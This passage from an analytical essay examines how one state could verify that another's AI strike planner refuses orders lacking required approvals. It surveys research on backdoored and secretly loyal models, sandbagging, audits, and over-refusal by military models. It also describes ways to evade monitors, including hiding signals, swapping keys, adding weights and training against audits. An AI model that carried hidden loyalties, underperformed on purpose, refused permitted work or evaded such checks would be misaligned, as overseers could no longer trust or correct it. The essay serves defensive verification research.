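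The chips also don't need to be impossible to open. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that because no hardware is absolutely tamper-proof, the right standard is tamper-evidence, comparable to the assurance the International Atomic Energy Agency provides. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check a random sample of chips for signs of interference. These checks would deter State B from tampering years before it needs the system, since any inspection might reveal it. They would do less to stop a ruler from breaking the seals on the night he needs the system, because inspectors would find the damage only after he had used it.

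### Three technical layers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical and use security features on the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as electric current. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues designed these layers for rules on AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. A strike-planning system is much smaller than those projects, and State A is looking for something much harder to detect than a large training run.

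The on-chip layer extends attestation to each output. Besides signing a record of what the machine loaded at startup, State B's chips would sign a certificate for each output, stating which model produced it from which input. The chips would also have secure boot, which allows them to run only approved system software. If that software always issued certificates, State B couldn't run the model without leaving a record. This layer would give State A the most direct view of the computation, but it depends entirely on chips that State A has reason to distrust. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust.

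Network taps are separate devices that record data as it moves between chips, between servers, or in and out of the building. Analysts then compare the recorded traffic with what the declared work should have produced. Engineers can add the taps to existing machines and design them purely for security. But capturing everything that passes between chips would require redesigning proprietary parts that sit beside the chips or share a package with them.

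Cankaya and colleagues designed a tap for the boundary of a data center in detail but didn't build it. The device hashes everything that crosses the boundary and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can later demand the original data behind any hash, which a separate secure facility then checks. The design needs no processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters give the inspected state its own copy of the light signal that carries the hashes, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaking out. The device also rewrites unused parts of the message format and evens out the timing, because the inspected state could hide a message in either. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts.

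The design is meant to prevent a data center from secretly sending out significant amounts of information, such as the results of undeclared work. State A also has to worry about very short messages, because an order to fire could be a single bit if State B's generals had agreed on the signal beforehand. The ruler might hide that bit in an ordinary weather report. The tap would hash the report correctly, and nobody who read it later would see anything wrong. State A would be better off with a tap on the line to the launch units and a rule that only messages in one rigid format may pass.

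The analog sensors measure the chips from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one on a single Nvidia H200 GPU running a small model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson clamped a probe to the GPU's power supply, recorded 23.4 hours of current, and built a detector using only recordings of the declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). The forbidden activity was training. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When short bursts of training alternated with declared work, it caught all 188 scored bursts, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

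These results are strong, but they depend on an honest reference recording. Kimpson also tested what happens if the operator secretly runs some training while the verifier records the declared work. The verifier used 340 stretches of recording to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 stretches of training to them made one form of hidden training undetectable to the monitor, which raised no alarms on declared work that might have revealed the problem. Openly running some training as a test wouldn't have revealed it either, because the monitor still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training.

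Kimpson's detector distinguishes training from ordinary use. Even with a perfect version, State A could not determine whether the command center was running the model that refuses unauthorized orders or a copy that obeys the ruler. The sensor could reveal that someone was retraining the model on the command center's own GPUs, but State B could avoid that by retraining it in another city and bringing the new weights in on a drive.

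### Re-running the logged computations

Suppose State B logs every input to its AI system, including any approvals, and every output. State A can then pick entries from the log, run the same inputs through the declared model on computers it trusts, and check whether the outputs match the log.

The recomputed values often won't match the recorded ones exactly, even if State B is honest. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. GPUs change the order depending on the software and on how many requests they process together. One solution is to accept a near match, although any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a protocol of this kind for auditing commercial AI services. The protocol uses hashes to show that nobody has altered the recorded data, then allows a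 small tolerance when comparing the recomputed values.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a verifier can often predict a chip's rounding errors if the operator records the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is split across chips, and how many requests the system handled at once. Cankaya's program runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. In tests on parts of a model with four billion parameters, it reproduced the GPUs' intermediate results down to the last bit. It can't do this reliably for some compressed models, which use operations whose order varies unpredictably. It also doesn't yet cover the design that most leading models use, in which only some parts of the model are active at a time. If State B's chips weren't Nvidia's, State A would have to study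 them in the same detail.

Exact matching can reveal a substituted model that comparing the text of answers could miss. If State B secretly replaced the declared model with a copy trained to obey the ruler, both models might give the same answer, word for word, when asked how much fuel a depot needs. Their internal numbers would still differ because their weights do. If the log includes a hash of some of those numbers from late in the computation, State A can detect the substitution by re-running the fuel question on the declared model. If the wrong model runs all the time, every log entry is false, so State A needs to re-run only one.

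Occasional cheating is much harder to catch. Let *f* be the fraction of logged computations that are false and *k* the number that State A re-runs at random. Each re-run has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest entry, so the chance of catching at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If one entry in a thousand is false (*f* = 0.1%) and State A re-runs 3,000 entries, it has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false entry. The size of the log hardly affects this chance as long as the log is much larger than the sample. Re-running the entries also takes little hardware. Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 requests to a large model in a day would take about three server processors for the raw arithmetic, and at least ten times as many to imitate the GPU's rounding.

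Now suppose the log has 10 million entries and exactly one is false, because the ruler used an override once. With the same 3,000 re-runs, State A's chance of finding it is 0.03 percent. Ten overrides would raise that to only 0.3 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single override, State A would have to re-run 9.5 million entries.

Cankaya says that the method works against someone who misreports a percentage of a large amount of computing. A state that secretly trains a forbidden model fits that description, because training takes an enormous number of computations and hiding them means falsifying much of the log. But a ruler who wants to attack his parliament needs only one order, and the computing behind it may be too small a share of the total for the method to detect.

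State A can improve its chances by focusing on orders to the launch units instead of sampling at random from the whole log. Most of the 10 million entries would be fuel estimates, map queries and drafts. If State B's system sends the launch units 400 orders a year, State A can re-run all of them. State A would still need to check that the log is complete, and the tap on the launch units' line could help. Each message on that line should match one logged order with valid approvals, and a message without a match would be evidence of a violation. This check covers only the lines that inspectors know about.

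Two problems would remain even if State A re-ran every entry in the log. First, re-running can show that the declared model produced an output, but not that the output was right. If the declared weights contain a trigger, the re-run will reproduce the improper approval and the entry will pass. Second, State A checks the log afterwards, so it might learn of an unauthorized strike from the news before its computers find the false entry. The method could deter officials who expect to answer for a violation later, but it would have less effect on someone who expects to have complete control of the country by then.

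### A data center that both states watch

State A can't re-run State B's computations without the weights and the inputs, and State B won't hand over either, partly because the inputs would include its targets. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a mutually verified data center, which both states would oversee and which would process one state's secret data without revealing it to the other.

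Hardware in State B's command center would hash the weights, inputs and outputs as the system worked and pass the hashes to State A, which would commit State B to its data without revealing it. State A would then choose which entries to check, and State B would bring their data to the shared center. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the hashes, re-run the computations, and release only the result. The result might be only "match" or "no match," much like the red or green light in a warhead inspection.

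Baker and colleagues suggest how two hostile states could run such a place. State A would supply and operate the computers, so that it could trust the answers. State B would control the building around them, including the cables, the doors and anything people took out, so that it could be confident that nothing but the answers got out. They note that the room might need a metal enclosure to block radio signals.

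The shared center would also let State A test the committed weights with its own invented orders without revealing those orders to State B. This secrecy matters because, as Harack points out, a state that knows the test questions in advance can prepare a model to pass them. If State A tested the model on State B's premises, State B could record every question and use it to train the next version.

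Even with this arrangement, State A needs good reason to believe that the hashes made in the command center describe the computations that really took place there. If State B controls the hardware that makes the hashes, it can commit to an invented log, bring the invented data to the shared center, and pass every check. But a device that only makes hashes is much simpler than a GPU, so two states that distrust each other have a better chance of agreeing on its design.

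### How much of this exists

Two pieces of the shared data center already work among partners who trust one another. Nvidia's recent GPUs support confidential computing, a set of features that includes attestation and is designed to keep the machine's owner from reading data while the chip is using it. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have used this kind of technology in a pilot to run agreed code on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks others could use the approach at scale today. He expects that using it for state secrets will take a few more years of research, engineering and policy work.

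The longer studies give similar estimates. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of development. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Some of these, such as counters that track how many operations a chip performs, would be of little use to State A anyway.

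Engineers began building and testing some of this equipment in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's own pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment on H100 servers and publishes its findings, including failures. These are the companies' own accounts, and Amodo reports no results from either project. The companies hope to make it possible to prove, among other things, that a computer is serving a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. This is very close to the proof of identity State A needs, although the companies have civilian AI development in mind.

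It is unclear how far the estimates apply to a command center. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verifiability as "very limited" now and only "limited" after the same effort, partly because militaries are secretive about them. State B's strike planner runs on servers in a building, which inspectors could in principle surround with taps and sensors. But State B would guard it at least as closely as its missiles, so the forecast for data centers is probably too optimistic for the command center.

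## Inspecting the weights, the configuration and the training records

Suppose State A has identified the right model, and its inspectors have the weights that run in State B's command center, the configuration and whatever training records State B kept. They still have to find out whether the system refuses an order that lacks one of the two approvals.

### Why nobody can read the rule in the weights

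In an ordinary program for checking approvals, a programmer could point to the line that makes it stop if either signature is missing, but a model's weights contain no such line. Printed at 5,000 to a page, the weights of a 70-billion-weight model would fill 14 million pages with nothing but numbers.

The model converts the text of an order into long lists of numbers. Each of its dozens of layers multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the weights and passes the results to the next layer, until the model produces a word. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. A refusal results from all these calculations together, and the same weight may help the model handle approvals, weather reports and French grammar, so inspectors can't find the rule for refusing unauthorized orders by looking at weights one at a time.

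Most white-box tools study a model's activations rather than its weights. But activations also depend on the input, which the inspectors have to choose. If three secret words make the model treat any order as approved, the activations may look normal until somebody types those words.

### What white-box tools look for

A probe is a simple formula that looks for one concept in the activations. To build one, inspectors could write several hundred orders with valid approvals and several hundred without, run them all through the model, and record the activations at one layer. A simple method is to average each group and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for approved orders and (1, 3) for unapproved ones. The difference is (2, −2), and the probe uses it to score any new order:

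score = 2 × (first number) − 2 × (second number)

An order with activations (2.8, 1.1) scores 3.4, which puts it on the approved side of zero. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the method is the same.

State A could look for orders that score as unapproved but the model carries out anyway. This mismatch would suggest an override rather than a misread document. However, a trigger might also shift the activations to the approved side, leaving no mismatch to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, mention earlier work in which simple probes detected "sleeper agents," which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. They add that it remains an open question whether such probes would work on deceptive models trained to resist detection.

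A probe finds only the concept that the inspectors thought of. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many concepts at once:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, that the autoencoder learned from a large amount of text. Each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes nearly all the *f* values to zero for any input, so a short list of features describes it. People or another AI model then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. When the model reads an unsigned order, inspectors might see features for military hierarchy, missing documents and refusal. A feature for the ruler's family name would be worth following up, though it wouldn't prove anything by itself.

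Inspectors can also compare the model with an earlier version. If State B made its strike planner by further training an openly available model, State A could download the original and concentrate on what changed. The same approach can work on two unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Qwen, a Chinese model, with Llama, an American one, using a tool that learns features for both together. In all six runs it lists, the tool found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that only Qwen had. In one of the six, it also found a feature for American political discourse that only Llama had.

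Unlike a political leaning such as Qwen's, a secret trigger doesn't show up in a lot of ordinary text. State B could also defeat the comparison by handing over an "earlier version" that already had the override in it, so the two files would differ only in harmless ways. If State B trained its model from scratch, State A would have only State B's word for which file came first.

Some methods look for statistical signs of tampering in the weights, so inspectors don't need to guess the three words. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program on hidden triggers, devotes a chapter to these methods. But they usually require training on many clean and tampered models. State A would have to make its own examples, and they would need to resemble a military model it may never have seen.

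### How often auditors succeed

In a blind test by Marks and co-authors (2025), four teams with different levels of access looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. The objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The test shows that an audit can succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often audits will succeed.

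AuditBench is a larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from the American company Meta. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They made four models for each behavior, 56 in all. Each model learned its behavior from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then received weaker or stronger training against confessing. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

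The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58 percent. It used a helper AI to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered success by three to four percentage points.

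The models most like those a deceptive State B would build were trained on example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded with these models only 22.2 percent of the time, and no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation. State B would presumably have more money and time than these researchers.

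White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One group of models was hiding a bias against AI regulation. The investigator found it in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a second model trained to describe activations in words. In another case, a model was cheating on coding tests, and the autoencoder turned up features about programming contests. The investigator didn't work out what they meant, though human experts or a stronger AI investigator might have. State A should be more worried about a tool that pushed the activations toward honesty. It made models claim faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

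The test could be harder or easier than auditing State B's system. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training leaves readable traces, so behavior that develops more diffusely might be harder to find. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a model without one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models. In this exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared two models that deliberately did badly on some tests and three honest models with odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours with white-box access, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and accused all three honest ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they classified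 two of the five correctly.

The probes correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model, but habits such as using double negatives also set them off. State B could train harmless oddities into its own model to cause such false alarms. State A would then have to choose between accusing State B on evidence that might be wrong and ignoring what its own probes detect.

Retraining was the auditors' most effective method. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every underperforming model. This method wouldn't work for an authorization check, because if inspectors trained State B's model on an example of obeying an unsigned order, it might start obeying unsigned orders whether or not it already had a hidden override.

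### When detection may be impossible

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection will detect. A backdoor here is a hidden way to change the model's answer using a secret key. The assumptions are roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

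How much of this result applies to State B depends on the inspectors' access. If they can only send inputs and read outputs, it covers any model that sorts inputs into categories. If they have the weights, it covers only two simple designs, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It doesn't cover transformers, the much deeper networks behind today's large language models.

Other researchers have begun to close that gap. *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026) cites a demonstration that someone can build a backdoor directly into a transformer so that no feasible method based on activations will detect it. The transformer only has to be able to compute a cryptographic hash. Such a backdoor would have to be built deliberately, though, whereas most known backdoors come from training on poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought poisoning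 would probably leave detectable signs, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes the same position.

This should reassure a company worried about hackers who may be able to slip bad data into its training but can't rewrite its model. It should reassure State A less, because State B owns the file and can set every number in it. A clean inspection is therefore weak evidence against an override that a capable state built to survive inspection. State B may not have such an override, though, and may not be able to make one easily for a working strike planner.

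Goldwasser and colleagues suggest trying to disable backdoors without finding them. One method adds random noise to each input to try to spoil the trigger, but it works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. It also suits photographs better than strike orders, because the noise could change the coordinates. State B could instead accept orders only on a short, rigid form. But even one eight-digit grid reference has 100 million possible values, and any of them could be the trigger.

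This is another reason for State B to put the check in a separate gate. A backdoored model could still draft an unauthorized order, but it couldn't produce the general staff's signature without the key. Inspectors would also have to search the gate's code for hidden functions, but that code might be only a few thousand lines long.

### The configuration

The configuration is much shorter than the weights, and inspectors can read most of it. It also needs the closest reading, because a small edit to it can change whom the system obeys without any change to the weights.

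| Item | Declared setting | Possible change | Who can then get an order released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Release a strike order only with both approvals | Add "or on the commander-in-chief's direct instruction" | The ruler alone |
| Credential list | One key for each office | Swap the general staff's key for an aide's | The defense ministry and the aide |
| Add-on weights | None | Load a small file trained on obedience to the ruler | The ruler, if the training worked |
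| Filter | Block any order with a missing approval | Exempt messages marked "exercise" | Anyone who can mark a message |
| Tool permissions | The model drafts orders and the gate sends them | Let the model send orders itself | Anyone who can get the model to agree |

Inspectors have to know which part of the system enforces the rule before they can tell which of these edits are dangerous. If the gate makes the final decision, changing the standing instructions will not get an unsigned order past it. If the model makes the decision, the filter and the permissions may be the only backup.

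The credential list is especially easy to misread. It might have two entries labeled "defense ministry" and "general staff," each followed by a long public key that the system uses to check that office's signatures. If a technician replaces the second key but leaves the label alone, the system will still require two signatures, and its logs will still record the general staff's approval. Inspectors can test for this by asking an officer at the general staff's offices to sign a random number, then checking the signature against the key on the list. A match shows that the office can sign, but someone else might be able to sign with the same key.

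Add-on weights are easy to overlook because they leave the main file alone. A block of 8,192 by 8,192 weights has about 67 million numbers. An add-on of the size used in AuditBench contributes the product of two thin blocks, one 8,192 by 64 and the other 64 by 8,192:

effective weights = original weights + (thin block × thin block)

The two thin blocks together have about 1 million numbers, 1.6 percent as many as the original. If State B merged an add-on into the main weights, the hash of those weights would change. If it kept the add-on in a separate file, the hash of the main file would still match the approved value.

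Inspectors can also miss a problem if they examine the weights and the configuration separately. In AuditBench, models trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 showed the hidden behavior when their standing instructions identified them as PRISM-4. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly warn that malicious standing instructions could contain the password for a backdoor. State B's instructions might open with "You are the planning assistant for Northern Command," which looks harmless but might be the trigger. Inspectors should therefore test the model with the exact instructions, add-ons and settings the command center uses.

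Inspectors also need to know that they have seen the whole configuration. A credential list might contain only an instruction to fetch the real list from another server. One safeguard is to record everything the program reads when it starts and follow each reference to its source. State B could still change a setting after the inspectors leave, and doing so would often take only seconds.

### What training records add

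The weights show only the outcome of training. The training records could include the data, the order in which it was used, the random numbers used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If someone trained State B's model to obey three secret words, the examples they used might still be in the data.

Lamerton and Roger tested this idea on Qwen models they had trained to encourage users with extreme views to commit violent or otherwise harmful acts that would help a particular politician. Black-box audits mostly missed the loyalty. The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random training conversations and rate how concerning each one was. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations rated most concerning were poisoned. The figure was three of five when a sixteenth was poisoned, and one of three when a thirty-second was.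 These counts are small, but one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation.

A password would be harder to spot in the records. Using the same training setup, Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to teach a model to respond to a fixed phrase every time, while the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 examples. They also cite research in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If State B's records had 10 million documents and 250 of them were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.25 percent chance of including at least one.

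State A could have an AI screen all the training data for poisoned text, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text. An attacker could get past it by planting a thousand times as much, which for a very large model would still be only 0.00029 percent of the training text. Some poisoned data also looks harmless. They describe an attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the bad behavior appeared in the data.

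State A would also need proof that the records belong to the model being inspected. Otherwise State B could train a clean model, save its records, and present them with a different model's weights. Inspectors could check by choosing a checkpoint, repeating the recorded training from there to the next checkpoint, and comparing the result with the saved copy. Outsiders usually can't repeat ordinary training runs exactly, so Banerjee and Aarne want research on runs that they could. They also warn that saving everything at every step would probably take too much storage.

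Even an exact repeat of the training might not expose a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed for simple models that a trainer can use honest data and the agreed method and still hide a backdoor in the choice of random numbers. Their remedies include letting the verifier supply these numbers or having several parties generate them together. State A would have to take part before the training began, so these remedies wouldn't work for any model that State B has already built. State B could reduce the problem by starting from a public model and recording only its own additional training, but State A could then study most of the strike planner for as long as it liked.

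Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, suggests that a defender has a strong advantage if nobody can swap the deployed model or its prompt, auditors can examine the model, and a tamper-proof record covers all the training data. Without the record, Forethought expects audits to be insufficient in the end. If attackers can also swap the model, they don't need to poison anything. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that the leading AI companies were in this last position.

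### Defenses that assume an honest developer

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, are fairly hopeful about finding this kind of tampering because a secret loyalty has to favor someone in particular, which gives investigators a place to start. They still think the threat is serious because researchers can already train open models to have loyalties that evade black-box audits. They also point to a deployed commercial model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with a loyalty that a company admits to, but an undisclosed one needs technical defenses.

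State A could draw up a short list of suspects, including the ruler, his relatives, the chief of the general staff and the head of the company that built the model. Inspectors could then compare the model's activations for an unsigned order from the ruler with those for the same order from an invented colonel. This approach works less well against a password, because a model that obeys three secret words will serve whoever learns them and doesn't have to favor anyone. Forethought considers a password that only removes a model's safeguards less alarming than a full secret loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against.

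The threat of secret loyalties is "addressable" in the sense that researchers know what to work on next. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists, among other open questions, whether interpretability methods, which study a model's internal workings, can detect secret loyalties at all.

In their IAPS report, Banerjee and Aarne treat the problem as one of security. They recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with an approved one, requiring several people to authorize any new deployment, and logging who approved it and what tests it passed. Developers would keep their data filters secret and test them by planting known bad samples. They would also audit the model at every checkpoint and keep monitoring it in use, in case the other measures fail. Banerjee and Aarne trust white-box audits more than black-box ones, although the AuditBench results don't clearly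 support this. They consider all these approaches significantly underdeveloped.

Most of these measures would work less well for a foreign inspector, because they depend on the developer wanting to find the backdoor, and State B may have put it there. State B could also write a false record before placing it in tamper-proof storage, which only prevents later changes. Requiring several people to sign off on a new model adds little protection if the ruler can dismiss all of them. Banerjee and Aarne describe a milder version of this problem in companies, where senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

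State B could also practice passing the audits. Forethought suggests that an attacker may have a very strong advantage if it can keep testing its work against the defender's audits. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and their investigator for other researchers, and State B could use them too. It could run every published tool on its strike planner and retrain the model until none of them found anything, then invite the inspectors in. State A might keep its best tools secret, but State B would want to examine any program before giving it access to the weights. The same conflict arose over equipment for inspecting warheads.

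State A could benefit from moving last, an advantage Forethought suggests giving to defenders. State B would commit to the hash of its weights and keep a copy under joint seal, so that inspectors could return years later with better tools. An official who planted an override today would run the risk that someone would eventually learn how to find it. This might deter an official who expected to be held accountable later, but it would not prevent the override's first use.

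The IAPS measures fit best if State B's government is honest and someone else, such as a supplier or an ambitious general, has tampered with the model. The government would then have its own reasons to keep accurate records and look hard for the override. State A would benefit from this without verifying any of it, much as the United States benefited from Soviet locks. But State A wouldn't know whether the government was honest, since a dishonest one could hand over very similar records.

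## Testing how the system responds to unauthorized orders

State A can also send State B's system many orders and see which ones it releases. This requires only black-box access, so State B could keep its weights secret. The results are also easy to explain to a minister with no technical background. We assume here that attestation or another method has already shown that the model being tested is the deployed one.

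### Choosing the orders

The inspectors need State B's authorization rules in writing, because they can't call a response wrong without knowing what the rules require. They can then take a complete, valid order and change one thing at a time.

| Type of order | What the inspectors change | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid order | Nothing | Release |
| Forged approval | Someone else wrote the general staff's approval, or copied it from an earlier order | Refuse |
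| Missing approval | Only the defense ministry has approved | Refuse |
| Officer exceeding his powers | A real officer with a real credential approves a strike outside his region | Refuse |
| Claimed emergency | Only the ministry has approved, and a message claims that an attack has destroyed the general staff's offices | Refuse, unless the rules name a substitute |

Each altered order forms a pair with its original, and the system passes the pair only if it refuses the altered order and releases the original. A system that refuses every order or releases every order fails every pair, and one that decides each order by coin toss passes about a quarter of them.

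Inspectors send orders in pairs, one authorized and one unauthorized, because the system can make two kinds of error. It can send out an order that lacks the required approvals (a wrongful release) or block an order that has them (a wrongful refusal). A test that used only unauthorized orders would not detect wrongful refusals, so even a server that was switched off would get a perfect score.

A working model could get nearly the same score for the wrong reason. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 221 realistic questions written by US Army veterans, who thought a model might consider them unsafe. The general-purpose model Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 percent of them, while DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8 percent. Even a model that the researchers' own company, EdgeRunner AI, had tuned for military use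 refused 96.7 percent. The questions had nothing to do with authorization, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models serve soldiers poorly. But if State B built its planner on a model like these, the planner might refuse an unsigned strike order because strikes are violent, and refuse a signed one for the same reason.

Wrongful refusals mainly hurt State B, but State A should care about them too. Officers who can't get valid orders through will want a way around the check, and State B's engineers will be under pressure to loosen it after the inspectors leave. FitzGerald and colleagues want military models that never refuse. Training a model toward that goal could also weaken any authorization check in its weights.

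The inspectors should also record why the system didn't release an order. FitzGerald and colleagues distinguished between refusals on safety grounds, evasive answers, admissions that the model lacked information, and blank replies, which probably came from a filter outside the model. The same distinctions would help State A. If the planner rejects an unsigned order because a map is missing, the inspectors have learned nothing about the authorization check and should send the order again with the map.

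The inspectors' scoring method can also introduce errors. When FitzGerald and colleagues relied only on another AI model to judge the answers, that model often marked full answers as refusals, typically because the violent content triggered its own safety training. State A can avoid most of these errors by checking whether an order appears on the line to the launch units.

Some failures appear only after several messages. A colonel might reword a refused order ten times, or first get approval for a reconnaissance flight, then for arming the aircraft, and only then ask for the strike. The software around the model might also treat a badly formatted refusal as a technical error and retry until the model produces an order it can send. Some trials should therefore be long exchanges with the complete system, in which the inspectors keep trying after the first refusal.

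### What a clean result proves

As with re-running log entries, a system that wrongly releases 0.1 percent of unauthorized orders has about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials. Inspectors who see 3,000 clean trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. In general, *n* clean trials put the rate below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, so showing that it is below 0.01 percent takes 30,000 clean trials.

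Whether 0.1 percent is low enough depends on how often someone can try. At that rate, a colonel who could send variations of an unauthorized order 700 times would have an even chance of getting one released. To limit such attempts, State B could have the system lock after a few refusals and alert both offices, much as newer permissive action links disable a weapon after several wrong codes.

The two states should fix the number of trials in advance and count every one. If State B could repeat the whole test ten times and keep the best result, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would have a 40 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. A single failure need not disqualify the system, since one failure in 3,000 trials raises the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent. But State B will probably retrain the model to fix the failure, and the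 inspectors then have to test the retrained model from the start with new orders.

Independence is harder to achieve than a large number. Inspectors could write 100 scenarios and produce 30 versions of each by changing names and dates, but a model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other 29 correctly too. Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation between 0 (versions of the same scenario are unrelated) and 1 (they always give the same result):

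effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (versions per scenario − 1) × correlation)

If 3,000 trials include 30 versions of each scenario, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 194 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly 1.5 percent, 15 times what it would be if all 3,000 trials were independent.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 nuclear policy scenarios. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts and ran each one five times per model, for about 380,000 responses. Because responses within a scenario are correlated, they treated the scenario as the unit of analysis. For the same reason, State A would do better to pay experts to write more scenarios than to run the same ones again.

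Some repetition is still necessary, because a model can respond differently to the same input. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, all five runs of a prompt gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. The researchers changed only the order of the options between runs, but their setup allowed the models some randomness. State B could set its planner to always choose the most likely answer, which would make it more consistent but not necessarily more correct.

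Even 3,000 independent trials support a conclusion only about orders like those the inspectors sent. Suppose an override responds to a secret 64-bit code, a string of 64 ones and zeros. There are about 18 billion billion such codes, so inspectors who tried a billion at random would have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of finding the right one. At a million guesses per second, they would need nearly 300,000 years for an even chance. The three secret words known to the ruler's aides are a weaker code. If each could be any of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion combinations, and a billion guesses would have an 8 in a million chance of including the right one.

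The 3/*n* rule is consistent with these figures. The test correctly measures the system's failure rate on randomly chosen orders, which is close to zero if the system fails only when it receives the code. But that rate doesn't apply to the ruler's order, because he won't choose it at random.

### An audit of models with a hidden loyalty

A loyalty to a person can be hard to find, even though many different inputs can trigger it, not just one code. Lamerton and Roger tested their Qwen models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights and secretly favored a particular politician. In new conversations where a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on those views about 70 percent of the time. They did so in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician and at most 2.5 percent of those where the user wasn't extreme, so almost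 any other user would have taken them for ordinary assistants.

The researchers gave auditors five levels of knowledge and used five static techniques, which rely on prompts written in advance. Auditors might ask the model directly whom it served, write the beginning of its answer, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had ten prompts, and the researchers ran each prompt three times, giving 30 completions for every combination of model, technique and level.

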